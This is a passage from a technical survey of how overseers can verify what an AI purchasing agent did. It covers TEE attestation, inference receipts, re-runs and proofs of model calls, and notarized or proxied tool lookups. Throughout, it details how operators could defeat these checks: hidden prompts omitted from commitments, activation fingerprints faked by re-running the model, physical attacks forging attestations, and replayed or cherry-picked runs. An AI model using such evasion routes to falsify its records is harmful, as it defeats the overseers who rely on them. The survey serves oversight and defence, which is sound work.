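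The researchers also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is limited because WireTap and TEE.fail have no score, and the chipmakers consider them out of scope.

The IETF has set up a working group called SEAT to standardise attested TLS. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. An earlier specification was withdrawn in July 2026. Its successor adds attestation after the handshake but keeps the early step, which Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say is still open to relay attacks. Their document is an informational draft, not an IETF decision. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes binding the attestation to the state of the current connection at the receiving end, without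 changing the service.

The harm a relay could do to the purchasing agent would depend on what records the agent keeps. If the agent compares each request with a receipt signed inside the TEE, it should notice if the relay changed an account number, unless the receipt's signing key has also leaked. It would not notice a relay that only read the traffic.

### Guarding the machine and proving where it is

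An attacker needs physical access to a server to install an interposer, so a well-guarded data centre offers real but incomplete protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as remaining risks. KU Leuven's researchers add that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

Ordinary attestation also does not show who holds the machine. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its processors, based on the chip's unique number. The verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from another machine would not pass, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

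Other schemes are narrower or slower. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much like Sakurai's certificates but only on Intel hardware, while AMD offers special attestation keys to registered cloud providers. Data Center Execution Assurance, for which Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds, relies on a separate security chip or a software version of one. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations, and additions need a majority vote. Its methods include having members witness machines in person.

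Sakurai counts the registry's procedures as a drawback because they are expensive. They may be worth the expense to an overseer who distrusts the operator, because the registry brings in outside witnesses instead of relying on an organisation to vouch for itself by issuing its own certificates.

Revocation limits the damage from a compromise only after somebody discovers it. Sakurai's design lets an organisation withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the maker, but Tsyrulnikov's draft defines no way to revoke a compromised platform. If a machine loses its certificate in September, an auditor also needs to know when the compromise began before relying on a receipt from March.

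Using hardware from several makers helps against some flaws. If an operator ran the same logging program on Intel and AMD machines and the overseer compared the results, an attacker could not falsify both records with *Mior* alone. But TEE.fail and DDRop affect both makers' hardware, so a second maker adds little protection against someone with access to both servers.

### When the operator owns the machine

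Proofs of location depend on the honesty of whoever holds the machine. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers. If the software firm in the invoice case keeps its servers in its own building, a certificate would correctly show that the firm holds the machine, which is what worries the manufacturer. The firm also controls the system software and has plenty of time, and there may be no one else there to notice it opening the server.

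Some cryptocurrency networks have already faced this problem, because they let anyone with a valid attestation join. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator on BuilderNet, a service in the Ethereum ecosystem, could extract secrets and trade on them undetected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes the WireTap researchers' advice that such networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes.

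The manufacturer could require the software firm to run the agent at a cloud company that vouches for its machines. The firm would then need help from inside the cloud company to mount a physical attack. This does not work if the operator is a cloud company or an AI developer with its own data centres. A regulator overseeing such an operator would also need physical safeguards, such as inspections, tamper-evident seals or servers in someone else's custody. Without them, attestation still protects against outside intruders and employees who cannot enter the server room, but it protects much less against the company itself deciding to falsify the record.

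### Signatures that have to last

Auditors may need to check an agent's records years after it acted, when the scheme used to sign them may no longer be safe. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026 does not name the weakened algorithms, so an auditor cannot tell from it which stored records are at risk.

Tsyrulnikov's format accepts only one signature scheme, Ed25519. Replacing it would require a new version of the format with its own identifier, and software that checks receipts would have to add support for that version. Allowing only one scheme per version prevents an attacker from substituting a weaker one, but it doesn't protect existing receipts if Ed25519 is broken. An attacker could still backdate a forgery in the old format, because the time in a receipt is only what the signing program reported.

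An independent date would expose that forgery. Tsyrulnikov describes placing a receipt inside a second signed statement and submitting that statement to a public log, which records when it arrived. If the operator does this before the break, and the log's record remains secure, an auditor can still tell the old receipt from a later forgery.

If receipts move to a new signature scheme, the hardware makers have to change their signatures too, because the attestation for the signing key is itself signed by the hardware and its maker. Anyone who could forge the maker's signature could certify a false key and use it to sign receipts under even the newest scheme.

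Until they do, whoever archives a receipt should deposit a hash of the full attestation evidence with an outside party. On Intel TDX, the hash of the attestation document in Tsyrulnikov's receipt is not enough, because it does not cover the separately supplied certificates and revocation lists needed to check that document.

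## What can a signed record of one model call prove?

Even when the hardware is sound, an attestation identifies a program but does not record what it did. To link the program to the €18,400 payment, someone has to sign a record of the model call that produced the payment order. Phala's receipts are a commercial example. Two published specifications go into more detail: the Attested Inference Receipt (AIR), for models that run inside TEEs, and AEX, for ordinary online services.

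### The Attested Inference Receipt

AIR is the draft format in which Tsyrulnikov binds a signing key to the TEE's attestation. The July 2026 version is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and it expires in January 2027. Each request to a model produces one receipt, typically under a kilobyte. After the model answers, the program in the TEE fills in 16 required fields and up to two optional ones, then signs them all. For the call that produced the payment order, these fields matter most:

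| Field | Content for the invoice call | How an auditor could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the model's files | Compare it with a known correct hash |
| Request hash | Hash of the request that contained the email and the directory's answer | Hash the stored request |
| Response hash | Hash of the payment order | Hash the stored response |
| Attestation hash | Hash of the TEE's attestation document | Obtain the document and hash it |
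| Measurements | Hashes of the software in the TEE | Compare them with the verified attestation |
| Nonce (optional) | A random number from the manufacturer | Only the manufacturer can recognise it |
| Time, model name, sequence number | Whatever the program reports | No way to confirm them |

The signature covers every field but proves only that the program wrote them. Tsyrulnikov therefore sorts the fields into three trust classes. Only the signature supports *self-asserted* fields, such as the time and the model's name. Anyone who holds the original data can confirm *externally corroborable* fields, including the request and response hashes. *Attestation-corroborable* fields become evidence only after an auditor verifies the attestation document and compares the fields with it.

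The program itself copies the measurements into the receipt. Until the auditor has made the comparison, they are no better evidence than the model's name, though they are easy to mistake for hardware evidence. The auditor should also insist on the measurements that identify the application, because on Intel TDX these are optional and the program chooses which ones to include.

A matching model hash shows that the receipt names the right files. To confirm that the program loaded those files, the auditor or another expert has to read its code. The running model may also differ from the files, for example if the server quantizes it, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory.

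A nonce protects only the party that picks it, so the manufacturer would have to get its own nonce into the software firm's request before the call. Tsyrulnikov's gateway accepts a nonce in a request header, but AIR doesn't specify how to send one.

The existing software is at the demonstration stage. On AWS Nitro, it performs the full check, from the receipt's signature to the measurements in the attestation. On Intel TDX, the attestation named in the receipt is not the one that carries the signing key. Under the draft's rules, those receipts count as signed logs with no proof that they came from a TEE.

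### What the request hash leaves out

Tsyrulnikov warns that the request hash may cover different bytes from those the model consumed. A model reads tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, so the server must first convert the request. It typically joins the system prompt, messages and tool outputs into one text with markers between them, and splits that text into tokens. An auditor who knows the software can repeat these steps.

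More serious changes could happen at the same stage. A server could hash the request on arrival and then add a sentence to the system prompt, or drop the oldest messages because the context was too long. The receipt would be genuine and its hash would match the software firm's copy, but the model would have received different text. The auditor can rule this out only by checking the attested program's code to see where it computes the hash and what it does to the text afterwards. The auditor also has to confirm from that code that the response came from the model, because the two hashes do not prove it.

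AIR also hashes the request as a single string. If the manufacturer wanted to confirm what the directory had answered, the software firm would have to disclose the entire request, including its system prompt. Tsyrulnikov lists separate hashes for the user's input, the system prompt, retrieved text and the tool log as possible additions to a later version. These would let the firm reveal one part and withhold the rest. Each hash would still be the program's own claim, which an auditor could confirm only with a copy of the part it covers.

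### AEX and the resellers

AIR needs a model that runs in a TEE. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a record that an ordinary provider could add to its API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The provider, or a gateway in front of it, signs a statement that a particular response belongs to a particular request.

An audit of unofficial resellers by Zhang and colleagues motivated Guan's work. They fingerprinted the endpoints of three resellers and traced the use of 17 such services in 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the audit appeared. Researchers who had relied on these services had no signed evidence of which model, or even which company, had answered their queries.

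Most model APIs exchange JSON, a text format made up of named fields such as "model" and "messages". AEX adds one field to the response, which contains the signature and commitments to the request and the response. In outline, the request commitment is

$$c = \text{SHA256}(\ell \,\|\, \text{JCS}(I(R, B, N))).$$

Here $\ell$ is a fixed label, $R$ is the request, $B$ is a rule for which parts of the request to cover, and $N$ is an optional nonce. $I$ combines the rule, the selected parts and the nonce in one JSON object. JCS is a standard way of writing out JSON, so that two copies of an object that differ only in spacing or field order give the same hash.

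Whoever sends the request chooses $B$ from three binding modes:

- *Full* covers the entire request.
- *Exclude* covers everything except certain named fields, such as a tracking number that a gateway adds.
- *Include* covers only certain named fields. It also records which of them were absent, so nobody can add one later unnoticed.

The choice of mode matters when the sender is under suspicion. The software firm could use the include mode to cover only the model's name, and the signature would be valid whatever the email contained. An overseer should require the full mode, or at least check that the rule covers the messages and the tool definitions.

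A provider may change a request for good reasons, such as filling in default settings or adding policy text. AEX lets it sign a second commitment, this one to the *effective request*, the version it ran after the changes it is willing to disclose. If intermediaries made the changes, each one signs a receipt with the commitment before its change, the commitment after it, and a label for the policy it applied. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the original request to the effective one, with the same binding rule and nonce throughout. The manufacturer would then know that a router had rewritten the request and which company ran the router, but not what the router had changed unless somebody disclosed the new text, because the receipts contain only hashes of the request.

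Responses often arrive in pieces. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request commitments, so a missing, added or reordered piece changes the final value. Intermediaries can sign receipts for changes to the response as well. If a router altered the account number in the payment order without signing for it, the response would no longer match the provider's commitment. This protects the manufacturer only if it trusts the right signer, because a dishonest router that signs the final record in its own name can attest to false content.

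Guan says that AEX does not prove there were no hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems. It also does not prove which model ran. The effective request is what the provider says it ran, so a provider can secretly add an instruction and leave it out of the commitment.

The scheme adds very little overhead. In 100 local runs of a prototype, the median time to verify a response ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. Guan used a simulator in place of a language model, so the tests show that the protocol works but give little evidence of how it would perform in a commercial service.

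### Why a second run can differ

With both AIR and AEX, the overseer has to rely on the signer, or the signer's code, for the claim that the response came from the request. The simplest check is to run the model again on the recorded request, but the second response often differs from the first.

One reason is deliberate randomness. A model scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Repeating the choice requires the seed, the number from which the software generated its random values.

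The other reason is rounding, which can change the output even under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and one different token can change everything that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same input gave 80 different outputs.

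GPU software can be written to add numbers in the same order regardless of load. Two runs on the same type of hardware then match exactly, so an auditor needs to repeat the run only once. Karvonen and colleagues still expect statistical checks to be necessary because providers use a mix of GPUs and software.

### Re-running the call with a tolerance

Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for rounding but not for much else. The provider and the checker share the seed, so both can compute the random noise $g_i$ for every possible token $i$. In the sampling method they study, the software picks the token

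$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i \,(s_i + T g_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score for the token and $T$ is the temperature, a setting for how random the output should be. The checker feeds the recorded request and response into its own copy of the model. For each token $t^*$ in the response, it then computes how far that token fell short of the checker's own choice:

$$\delta = (s_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (s_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

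If the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. It is small if rounding flipped a near-tie between tokens, and large if the model would not have produced the recorded token. The check usually takes less computing time than the original call because the checker processes the finished response all at once.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and checker. The average $\delta$ over 300 tokens distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the full-precision version almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, to the precision of the model's stored record of the conversation, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, when honest providers could be using different GPUs, the average $\delta$ did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1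 from 1.0.

A payment order might contain fewer than a hundred tokens. For a single payment, Token-DiFR is therefore better at catching a wrong account number, which should produce a few very large values of $\delta$, than at catching a slightly degraded model. The auditor should check the largest values as well as the average, since a few wrong digits could barely change the average over a long response.

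Other methods need fewer tokens because the provider also saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values, called activations, during the call. The checker re-runs the model and compares the new activations with the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) tested a similar method on four models, and the check rejected every response that came from a different model. The method also detected altered prompts, including some that differed by only four tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found TOPLOC's method less successful with small deviations such as quantization.

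A more basic weakness of fingerprints is that they can match text the model didn't generate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, run the correct model over it and record the activations, which produces a perfect match. A person could write a payment order to the stranger's account and get a valid fingerprint for it this way.

These checks all require a copy of the model, the full text of the request and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that a customer of a closed model never has them. If the purchasing agent used an open-weight model and the software firm kept the request and seed, the manufacturer could have the call re-run. With a closed model, the manufacturer would need the provider's cooperation or an auditor with access to the provider's systems.

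An outsider without a copy of the model can still send new questions to the endpoint and compare its answers statistically with those of the official service. Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of two such methods on six endpoints whose true models they knew. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. These error rates are reasonable for choosing a supplier, but neither method examines the disputed call.

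### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets an overseer check a call without having the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. For each call, it proves that the committed model produces this response when given this request and seed. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the parameters.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. The prover records the values that arise inside the model during the call, commits to them, and encodes them as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so the verifier can catch a false value by checking the polynomials at random points instead of repeating the computation. A hash of the prover's commitments determines those points, so the prover cannot choose convenient ones. Solberg calculates that a false claim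 has about a $2^{-103}$ chance of surviving each round of the protocol.

The computation needed for such proofs has fallen quickly. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical, citing an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response, based on an earlier system and a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The table uses Solberg's figures for both systems, except for FlashProve's overhead, which comes from Song.

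| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Maverick: 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB |
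| Hides the model's parameters | No | Yes |
| What one proof covers | Every token of the response | One token by default |

At public prices for GPU time, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. If the purchasing agent made 300 calls of that length, proving them all would cost about $19 and occupy a GPU for nearly eight hours. Proving only the calls that moved money, or only the disputed ones, would be more sensible, provided the software firm had kept the requests and seeds.

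Sable suits open-weight models, because its proofs reveal some information about the parameters. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. FlashProve avoids this leak, but its default proof covers only the next token after a passage of text, under greedy decoding. An optional policy checks every token of a stored response against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a response that someone has cut short still passes as a complete, shorter one.

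Rounding is a problem here too. Both systems avoid it by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to its customers. On one set of test passages, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The Qwen3 versions came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so the loss of ability may be small. But a provider that ran the ordinary model could not count on proving its responses afterwards, even if it was honest.

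*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up some certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the internal values but reveals only those along a path through the network. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. An older system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove the same inference and 2.36 seconds to check it. The faster method assumes separability, roughly that a different computation would leave noticeably different internal values. This is an empirical claim that could fail for some models.

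FlashProve-Next, Song's own proposal rather than an Anthropic release, also relies on samples but lets the provider keep using the ordinary model. The provider commits in advance to the model, its number formats and its hidden prompts. After each response, it proves that a random selection of steps was correct to within normal rounding. At the default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose that threshold to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and says that small changes to the output fall outside the guarantee. Changing only the account number in a payment order, for example, would fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Producing the proof is still the largest overhead,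 and took the prototype 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Would a different prompt be noticed?

Suppose the committed request contains the supplier's correct account number, but someone at the model provider adds a hidden instruction to pay the stranger, and the model obeys. An AIR receipt would expose this only if the attested program computed the request hash after that person added the instruction. An AEX signature would not expose it, because the provider could omit the instruction from the effective request.

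A full proof in the style of Sable would expose the hidden instruction if it changed the response. Given only the committed request, the model would not have produced the stranger's account number, so the provider could not prove that it had. If the instruction made no difference, the proof would succeed, but the committed request alone would have led to the same payment order. With FlashProve's default policy, the result would depend on which token the proof covered, so the overseer would have to ask for proofs of the digits in the account number.

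Many commercial services add a secret system prompt to every request for legitimate reasons, and a proof based on the visible request alone would fail for them. FlashProve-Next therefore includes the hidden prompt in the provider's published commitment. A provider that switched prompts for one customer would then fail the check. The overseer could confirm that the prompt matched the commitment but could not read it, and so could not tell whether it was harmless.

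Re-running the call with Token-DiFR should also work, for much the same reason as a full proof. The checker's copy of the model would score the correct digits much higher, so $\delta$ would be large wherever the stranger's number appeared. This is inferred from how the method works, because Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings, not altered prompts.

Activation fingerprints would catch a provider that recorded them during the original call, as in the tests of *TOPLOC*. A more careful provider would generate the payment order with the hidden instruction, rerun the model without it on the committed request and the finished order, and submit the fingerprint from that second run. The extra run takes little compute, so an overseer who suspects the provider should not rely on fingerprints alone.

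## How can an outsider check where a document or tool output came from?

If an employee of the software firm swapped the account number before the model call, a receipt for the call would not show it. To detect the swap, the manufacturer needs separate evidence of what the directory returned. That evidence can come from a notary that takes part in the connection to the directory and signs an attestation of it, a program in a TEE that relays the lookup and attests the exchange, or the directory itself, if it signs its answer.

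### Why a saved web session proves nothing

The agent would normally query the directory over HTTPS, which protects web traffic with TLS. A recording of that connection wouldn't prove to an outsider what the directory answered. The directory has to prove its identity when the connection opens, but it then authenticates everything it sends with secret keys that both ends share. The software firm holds those keys too, so it could write a false answer and authenticate it exactly as the directory would have.

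*Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), by the developers of TLSNotary, an open-source tool for notarizing web sessions, therefore equates such a recording with a screenshot. Somebody else has to take part while the session is running, because no cryptography can make up for their absence afterwards.

### Notarized sessions

In a notarized TLS session, the client and a notary jointly act as one end of the connection. They use multi-party computation, which lets two parties compute a result from secrets that neither reveals to the other. Neither ever holds the full session keys, so the client cannot forge an answer by itself. For the bank-account lookup, the process would be:

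1. The software firm's machine and the notary open a connection to the directory together. The directory sees an ordinary visitor and needs no changes.
2. The firm's machine sends the query and reads the answer. The notary sees only encrypted data.
3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the exchange.
4. The firm gives the manufacturer the signed commitment and the parts of the exchange it chooses to reveal, such as the supplier's name and account number. It can keep its directory password hidden.
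5. The manufacturer checks the notary's signature, the directory's identity and the match between the revealed text and the commitment.

The firm can hide text to protect passwords, but it could also hide a warning that the supplier had closed the account. An overseer should require the whole answer and allow redactions only in the request.

The notary's signature is reliable only if the notary is honest, because a dishonest notary could conspire with the client to invent a session. The manufacturer could avoid this risk by running the notary itself, but it would have to be online for every lookup, and a court or an insurer would have to trust the manufacturer. If several outsiders need convincing, TLSNotary suggests an independent notary, or several whose separate signatures must agree. The software firm should not run the notary, because it could then sign for a lookup that never happened.

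Joint computation is slow, so TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes an alternative in which the notary connects to the server and forwards encrypted traffic that it cannot read. After the session, the client proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret behind the session's keys and that those keys match the traffic the notary recorded. However, an attacker who controls the network between the notary and the server could redirect the connection to a fake server. Some websites also block visitors from data centres, where a notary is likely to be.

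TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) timed joint computation and proxy mode with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. Joint computation took 3.6 seconds on a simulated fibre connection and 14.5 on cable, while proxy mode took 1.0 and 1.6 seconds. Joint computation is slower mostly because the client must upload about 30 MB before the connection opens. At 1 gigabit per second, proxy mode was only 1.8 times as fast. An agent in a data centre usually has a connection that fast, so an overseer has little reason to accept proxy mode's extra network risk.

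TLSNotary released its first beta on 14 November 2026. The software already had real-world users, but the project was still working towards general availability. An undated roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind TLSNotary, lists support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, as paused. If it is still paused, the method would not work with a directory that accepts only TLS 1.3.

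### Relaying the call through a TEE

A TEE proxy is a program that runs in protected hardware between the agent and an outside service. It opens its own encrypted connection to the directory, forwards the query, and attests both the query and the answer. According to *πCreds* (2026), this approach began with a system called Town Crier, while the cryptographic approach that TLSNotary uses began with DECO. Neither approach requires the source to change anything.

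The proxy's measurement is useful only if its code passes text along unchanged. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a router called AEGIS that keeps this code to 851 lines and leaves billing and account selection outside the TEE. The measured software also fixes which destinations the proxy may contact, so the operator cannot send a request to a look-alike server. To test whether outsiders could audit the code, the researchers planted ten violations of its rules. One commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request. It is designed to protect the customer during a model call, so a version for the directory would also need to sign each exchange for later use.

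Unlike a notary, a TEE proxy handles the text unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues point out that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, can extract data from a TEE without changing what its program does. They therefore recommend TEE proxies for public or low-sensitivity data, such as market prices, and notarized sessions for calls that contain passwords or private prompts.

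Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, recently switched from a notary-like system to a TEE. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) reports that verifying a payment now takes under a second, down from about thirty. TLSNotary has an interest in the older approach, but it concedes that the switch made false confirmations harder to produce, because Peer alone held the old signing key, whereas the new key is available only to code that AWS attests. TLSNotary objects on privacy grounds, because the customer's login details now pass through the TEE in readable form.

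An overseer worried about false records would care more about the first point than the second. But that benefit depends on who has physical access to the machine. A software firm that hosted its own proxy could use one of the physical attacks on TEEs to forge an attestation, and then use that attestation to forge an answer from the directory. The proxy should therefore run on hardware that the firm cannot physically access.

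The two methods also work together. A notary inside a TEE still has access only to encrypted traffic, and its operator cannot easily sign for a session that never took place. In a test by Grigor and colleagues, running the notary in an Intel TDX machine raised the total time for 32 model calls by about 12%, from 136 to 152 seconds.

### VET and the agent identity document

A purchasing agent calls both a model and a directory, and the best proof for one may not suit the other. VET, a framework Grigor and colleagues published in December 2025, allows a different kind of proof for each component. Its *agent identity document* lists the model and every tool, with a description of each and whatever a checker needs to verify its output, such as a web address and a notary's public key.

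For web calls, the document also includes hashes of two small programs. One turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts the result from the response. The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so an operator who replaces the model or the notary creates an agent with a different identifier.

To check a payment order, the manufacturer would verify each component's proof and then confirm that the proofs are consistent with one another. If the directory's notarized answer contained the supplier's account but the next request to the model contained the stranger's, the check would fail. A notarized lookup alone would not reveal the mismatch, because it shows what the directory sent to the firm's machine, not what the machine passed on to the model.

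Grigor and colleagues' composition theorem gives the strength of the combined proof:

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{agent}} = \text{Adv}_{\text{model}} \cap \bigcap_{t} \text{Adv}_t.$$

Each $\text{Adv}$ is the set of attackers that a proof can withstand, and $t$ runs over the tools. If a checker accepts a false output even though the components fit together, at least one component's proof must be false, and by assumption no attacker in the shared set can produce a false proof. If the purchasing agent used a notary for its model calls and a TEE proxy for the directory, the guarantee for the whole payment would not hold against an attacker who could break the TEE, however secure the notary was.

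Grigor and colleagues timed five commercial models with a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response. The figures in brackets are multiples of the time for a direct call.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarized, 1st message | Notarized, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05) | 3.30 s (1.51) | 7.30 s (3.35) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09) | 2.46 s (1.37) | 6.61 s (3.67) |
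| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02) | 5.34 s (1.16) | 8.86 s (1.93) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00) | 1.33 s (1.77) | 5.94 s (7.89) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18) | 1.59 s (1.77) | 6.03 s (6.70) |

The proxy added at most about 20% to the time a call took. Notarization added roughly 15 to 80% for the first message, and by the 32nd message a notarized call took about two to eight times as long as a direct one. The slowdown grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with each call, and the work of notarizing depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. The last column may overstate the slowdown a little, because the researchers measured the direct time only for a single message.

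Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically under threefold. That matches the average over a 32-message session with Haiku 4.5, about 4.2 seconds per message against 1.8, but four of the five models exceeded threefold by the end. The test conditions were also favourable, since the notary was only about five milliseconds from the agent.

The researchers had to work around a limit on session size. The notary could handle only six messages in one long session, so they opened a new, larger session in the background during each call, which also cut the setup time from 9.8 seconds to about 1.5. Even so, their own notary accepted at most 64 KB in each direction, and the public one they tested accepted only 4 KB of outgoing data. At about four characters per token, 64 KB is around 16,000 tokens of English, which an agent that reads long documents can easily exceed. The method better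 suits the directory lookup, which involves little text and happens once per invoice.

VeriTrade is a case-study agent that trades cryptocurrency. It gets prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket, gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5, and places the trade on an exchange called CoW Swap. The market data is public, so VeriTrade retrieves it through a TEE proxy. It notarizes the model calls because they contain an access key and may contain private prompts. With each trade, it submits a record that anyone can check.

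The researchers also tried a TEE proxy for the model calls. Over 20 runs of each version, a decision, including its proof, took an average of 4.2 seconds with the proxy and 5.8 with notarization. They judged the extra 1.6 seconds acceptable for an agent that trades only periodically, and it would surely be acceptable for one that pays invoices.

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in VET:

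- An operator can run the agent repeatedly and show only the result it likes.
- It can replay an old proof, because VET does not establish when a session took place.
- Anyone who steals the notary's signing key can forge sessions.
- The framework covers one model that calls tools in sequence, not a group of agents working in parallel.

The researchers suggest trusted timestamps or public randomness to prevent replay. Web lookups may have an easier partial remedy, because servers normally include the date and time in each response. If the manufacturer required the firm to reveal the directory's timestamp, it could detect an answer from before the supplier changed banks. It could not detect whether the firm had made two lookups on the same day and concealed one.

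### Receipts from the service itself

If the directory signs its answers, the manufacturer needs neither a notary nor a TEE. Guan describes an existing web standard for this, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), which lets a service sign its response together with parts of the request. If the signature didn't cover the request, the firm could present a signed account number as the answer to a question about a different supplier.

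A signed response still goes to the software firm, which can lose it or withhold it. Sello, the protocol that Figuera proposed in May 2026, gets the evidence to the agent's owner by another route. The directory would create an encrypted receipt and publish it in a transparency log, an append-only public record:

1. The manufacturer gives its agent an authorization token, a signed credential that the agent must present when it calls a service. The token contains the manufacturer's public encryption key.
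2. The directory verifies the token and answers the lookup.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the query and answer. It encrypts the receipt with the manufacturer's key and signs the result.
4. It submits the receipt to the log, which it can do after answering the agent.
5. The manufacturer searches the log for the hash of its token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

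The software firm cannot redirect the receipts by putting its own encryption key in the token, because that would invalidate the token's signature. Readers of the log cannot see what the agent did, but they can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. A competitor could therefore learn how often an agent uses the directory.

In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to check, not counting the time to reach a public log. Each receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of the length of the answer.

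The receipts contain only hashes, which keeps them small but limits what an outsider can learn from them. Suppose the software firm claims that the directory returned the stranger's account. If the hash of that answer doesn't match the receipt, the manufacturer knows that the firm's version is false, but not what the directory actually returned. If the rest of the answer is predictable, the manufacturer could put the supplier's true account number in the same text, hash it, and compare the result with the receipt. It would be simpler for the directory to put the account number in the receipt itself, since Sello lets services add their own fields.

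Sello also addresses stolen signing keys. A thief could put any date in a forged receipt, so the owner relies on the time the log recorded it and rejects any receipt logged after the service revoked the key. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation would still pass.

The firm could more easily avoid leaving evidence by skipping the lookup and inventing an account number. It could also query the directory with its own token, and the receipt would then go to the firm. But if the manufacturer requires a lookup for every invoice, it can treat any payment without a matching receipt as suspect. The manufacturer would still have to consider whether the log had returned every receipt it held, which Sello does not guarantee.

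Collusion is harder to detect. If the directory's owner helped the firm by signing a false receipt, nothing in the receipt would reveal it. Figuera defends against this by involving several independent services, since the bank's receipt for the payment might contradict the false one. This makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out.

The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that regulators might require receipts, payment systems might make them a condition of settlement, or customers might pay more for services that provide them. Other forms of evidence from tools are also scarce. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), public MCP servers do not publish attestation documents, so an agent's software has to rely on a description signed locally. Notarized sessions and TEE proxies are more practical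 for now, because the overseer can use them without waiting for the directory to cooperate.

### Signed documents

None of these methods establishes who wrote the emailed invoice, so evidence of authorship has to come with the document. If the agent retrieved the email from a mail provider's website, a notarized session would show that the provider held that message, but anyone could have written it.

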